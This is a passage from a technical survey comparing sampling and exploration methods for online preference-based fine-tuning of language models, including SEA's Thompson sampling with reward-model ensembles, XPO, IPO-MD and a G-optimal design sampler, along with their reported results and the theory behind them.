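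The strength of the bonus had a modest effect. With α at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, the final Llama scores were 33.8%, 35.5% and 34.8%. Bai and colleagues suspect that the bonus encourages long answers, because these are more likely to be new. With the bonus, Zephyr's answers grew from 1,633 to 1,739 characters over the three rounds, but they also reached 1,717 with ordinary DPO.

### Thompson sampling with several reward models

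*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds exploration to the choice of responses. Its method, SEA, adapts Thompson sampling, a 1933 technique for choosing between options of uncertain value. The learner picks a plausible estimate of the rewards at random, then acts as though it were true. When there is little evidence, the plausible estimates differ, so the learner tries many options. As evidence accumulates, the estimates converge and the learner settles on the best option.

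In SEA, the plausible theories are an ensemble of small reward models that share a frozen language model but have different final layers. One step works as follows:

1. The policy writes several candidate responses to a prompt.
2. A randomly chosen reward model picks its favourite, which becomes the first response.
3. The second response is the candidate whose chance of beating the first varies most across the ensemble.
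4. The labeller compares the two, and the ensemble and the policy both train on the result.

Suppose three reward models each give candidate X a 50% chance of beating the first response, but give candidate Y chances of 10%, 50% and 90%. Both candidates average 50%, but a label on Y would reveal more because it would show which reward models are wrong. The models agree on X, which may simply be as good as the first response.

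SEA also has the ensemble label some pairs itself, which gives the policy extra training data without using the labeller.

Liu and colleagues tested SEA in a fully online loop on TL;DR summaries, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. A Skywork reward model served as both labeller and judge. They plotted how often the model's summaries beat the dataset's own, by number of labels used. SEA beat plain online sampling at all three sizes and with three losses, and with DPO it needed between a fifth and a half as many labels to reach the same win rate. They didn't plot reward against KL divergence, so SEA may only have gained reward with fewer labels, without achieving a higher reward at a given KL divergence.

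A test of SEA's components with a 1-billion-parameter model is more informative about sampling. Letting the ensemble choose the pairs in plain online DPO improved the win rate, and adding the ensemble's own labels improved it further. The first change leaves the policy's loss and the number of external labels the same, so its gain must come from choosing better pairs. Training the policy also mattered, since a version that left it fixed and used the ensemble to pick the best of several answers stopped improving once the reward models had converged.

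The best rule depends on who supplies the labels. If customers label responses while using a live product, both responses should be good, and choosing two favourites from the ensemble gave the best answers during training. If paid annotators supply the labels, only the final policy matters. The rule in the steps above produced the best final policy, followed by choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome. Choosing two favourites came last, perhaps because the policy learns little from comparing two similarly good responses.

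SEA resembles the stronger best-of-8 baseline that Feng and colleagues did not test. Its results show that separate reward models can make selection worthwhile, but none of these experiments compared SEA with PILAF.

Liu and colleagues also retested XPO in the same loop. It finished slightly ahead of plain sampling at 1 billion parameters but behind it at the two larger sizes. When GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as the labeller, XPO beat plain sampling after an unstable start. A rule that picks pairs by their gap in implicit reward, much like the one Oh and colleagues tested, helped the smallest model when the reward model labelled the pairs but eventually fell behind plain sampling when GPT-4o-mini did. Only SEA did better than plain sampling with both labellers.

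### Mixtures with the reference model and designed pairs

IPO-MD, proposed by Calandriello and colleagues (2024), keeps generation closer to the reference model by drawing both responses from a mixture of the policy and the reference model. It trains with the IPO loss and takes its mixture from Nash-MD, an earlier method that combines the two models' probabilities geometrically. For a single token, an equal geometric mixture is the same as averaging the logits, which is the rule for the second response in the policy-guided mixture. The resulting responses are less extreme than the policy's own, but the mixture does not specifically help find responses that both models rarely give. Because IPO-MD also uses a different loss from DPO, comparing it with online IPO isolates the effect of its sampler.

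Kim and colleagues instead propose a sampler that takes half its pairs from the current policy and half from a distribution fixed before training starts. The fixed distribution is based on G-optimal design, a statistical method that chooses measurements to minimize the largest remaining uncertainty. For each prompt, the method finds a distribution over responses that keeps the largest uncertainty low. It then sets how often to use each prompt.

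In the example with A and B, the design samples each response half the time, no matter how rarely the reference model produces A. Half of the pairs then compare A with B, so the labeller finds out almost immediately that A is better.

Two rounds are enough because each half of the data has a different job. In the first round, the designed pairs make the estimated rewards reasonably accurate everywhere, so the resulting policy covers the responses that the ideal policy would give. In the second, that policy's own responses provide precision where it matters. For a target error ε, the number of pairs per round grows in proportion to

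d × R² / ε²

apart from logarithmic factors, with d features and a maximum distance R between the ideal policy's weights and the reference model's. The coverage number, which can grow exponentially with R, has disappeared. The theoretical algorithm of Xiong, Dong and colleagues needs about d rounds and has to work out a new exploring policy after each.

The design is impractical to compute for a language model. It requires a fixed list of features for every possible response, of which there are far too many, and a separate calculation for every prompt. Many of the responses that look informative in theory would also be nonsense and not worth annotating. Kim and colleagues' language-model experiments used ordinary on-policy sampling and didn't test the design.

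### Does plain sampling explore enough?

Kim and colleagues argue that plain on-policy sampling improves its own coverage without any exploration bonus, while Xie and colleagues argue that it can miss the best response for an exponentially long time. The two theorems are compatible because Kim and colleagues' guarantee applies only if each batch is large enough for the starting model's coverage. They accept that this initial requirement is unavoidable when the pairs come from the starting model. In the example, the first batch would need about a million responses to have a good chance of including A. Once A appears and wins, the policy generates it more often and coverage improves quickly. The practical disagreement is about how often a useful starting model is this unlikely to give a good response.

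The experiments so far mostly favour plain sampling. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers*, switching from the reference model's responses to the policy's own gained 4.5 to 5 points, and the more elaborate mixture added only 0.9 to 2.4 more. XPO's lead in its own test was within the noise, and that lead disappeared for larger models in Liu and colleagues' main retest.

SEA is the strongest evidence that plain sampling wastes labels, but it doesn't show that plain sampling misses rare responses. All of SEA's candidates come from the policy, so its advantage comes from picking more informative comparisons among responses that were already available. The same is true of the mathematics experiment in which Xiong, Shi and colleagues got better results by adding solutions from the previous policy.

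Summaries and everyday chat are also poor tests of Xie and colleagues' concern, because a fine-tuned model already answers most such prompts well some of the time. Their motivating example is a new mathematical proof, which is hard to produce by chance but much easier to check. A fair test would use problems that the starting model solves perhaps once in 100,000 attempts, with a reliable checker as the labeller and a small β.

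Such a test should also separate the effect of the sampler from that of the loss. For XPO, this takes four runs, with the optimism term on or off and the second response drawn from either the policy or the reference model. The results on Safe-RLHF and Iterative-Prompt already cover the two runs without the term, where the reference model's responses brought no clear benefit by the third round. If XPO does find rare responses, the optimism term is probably responsible, alone or combined with the pairing.
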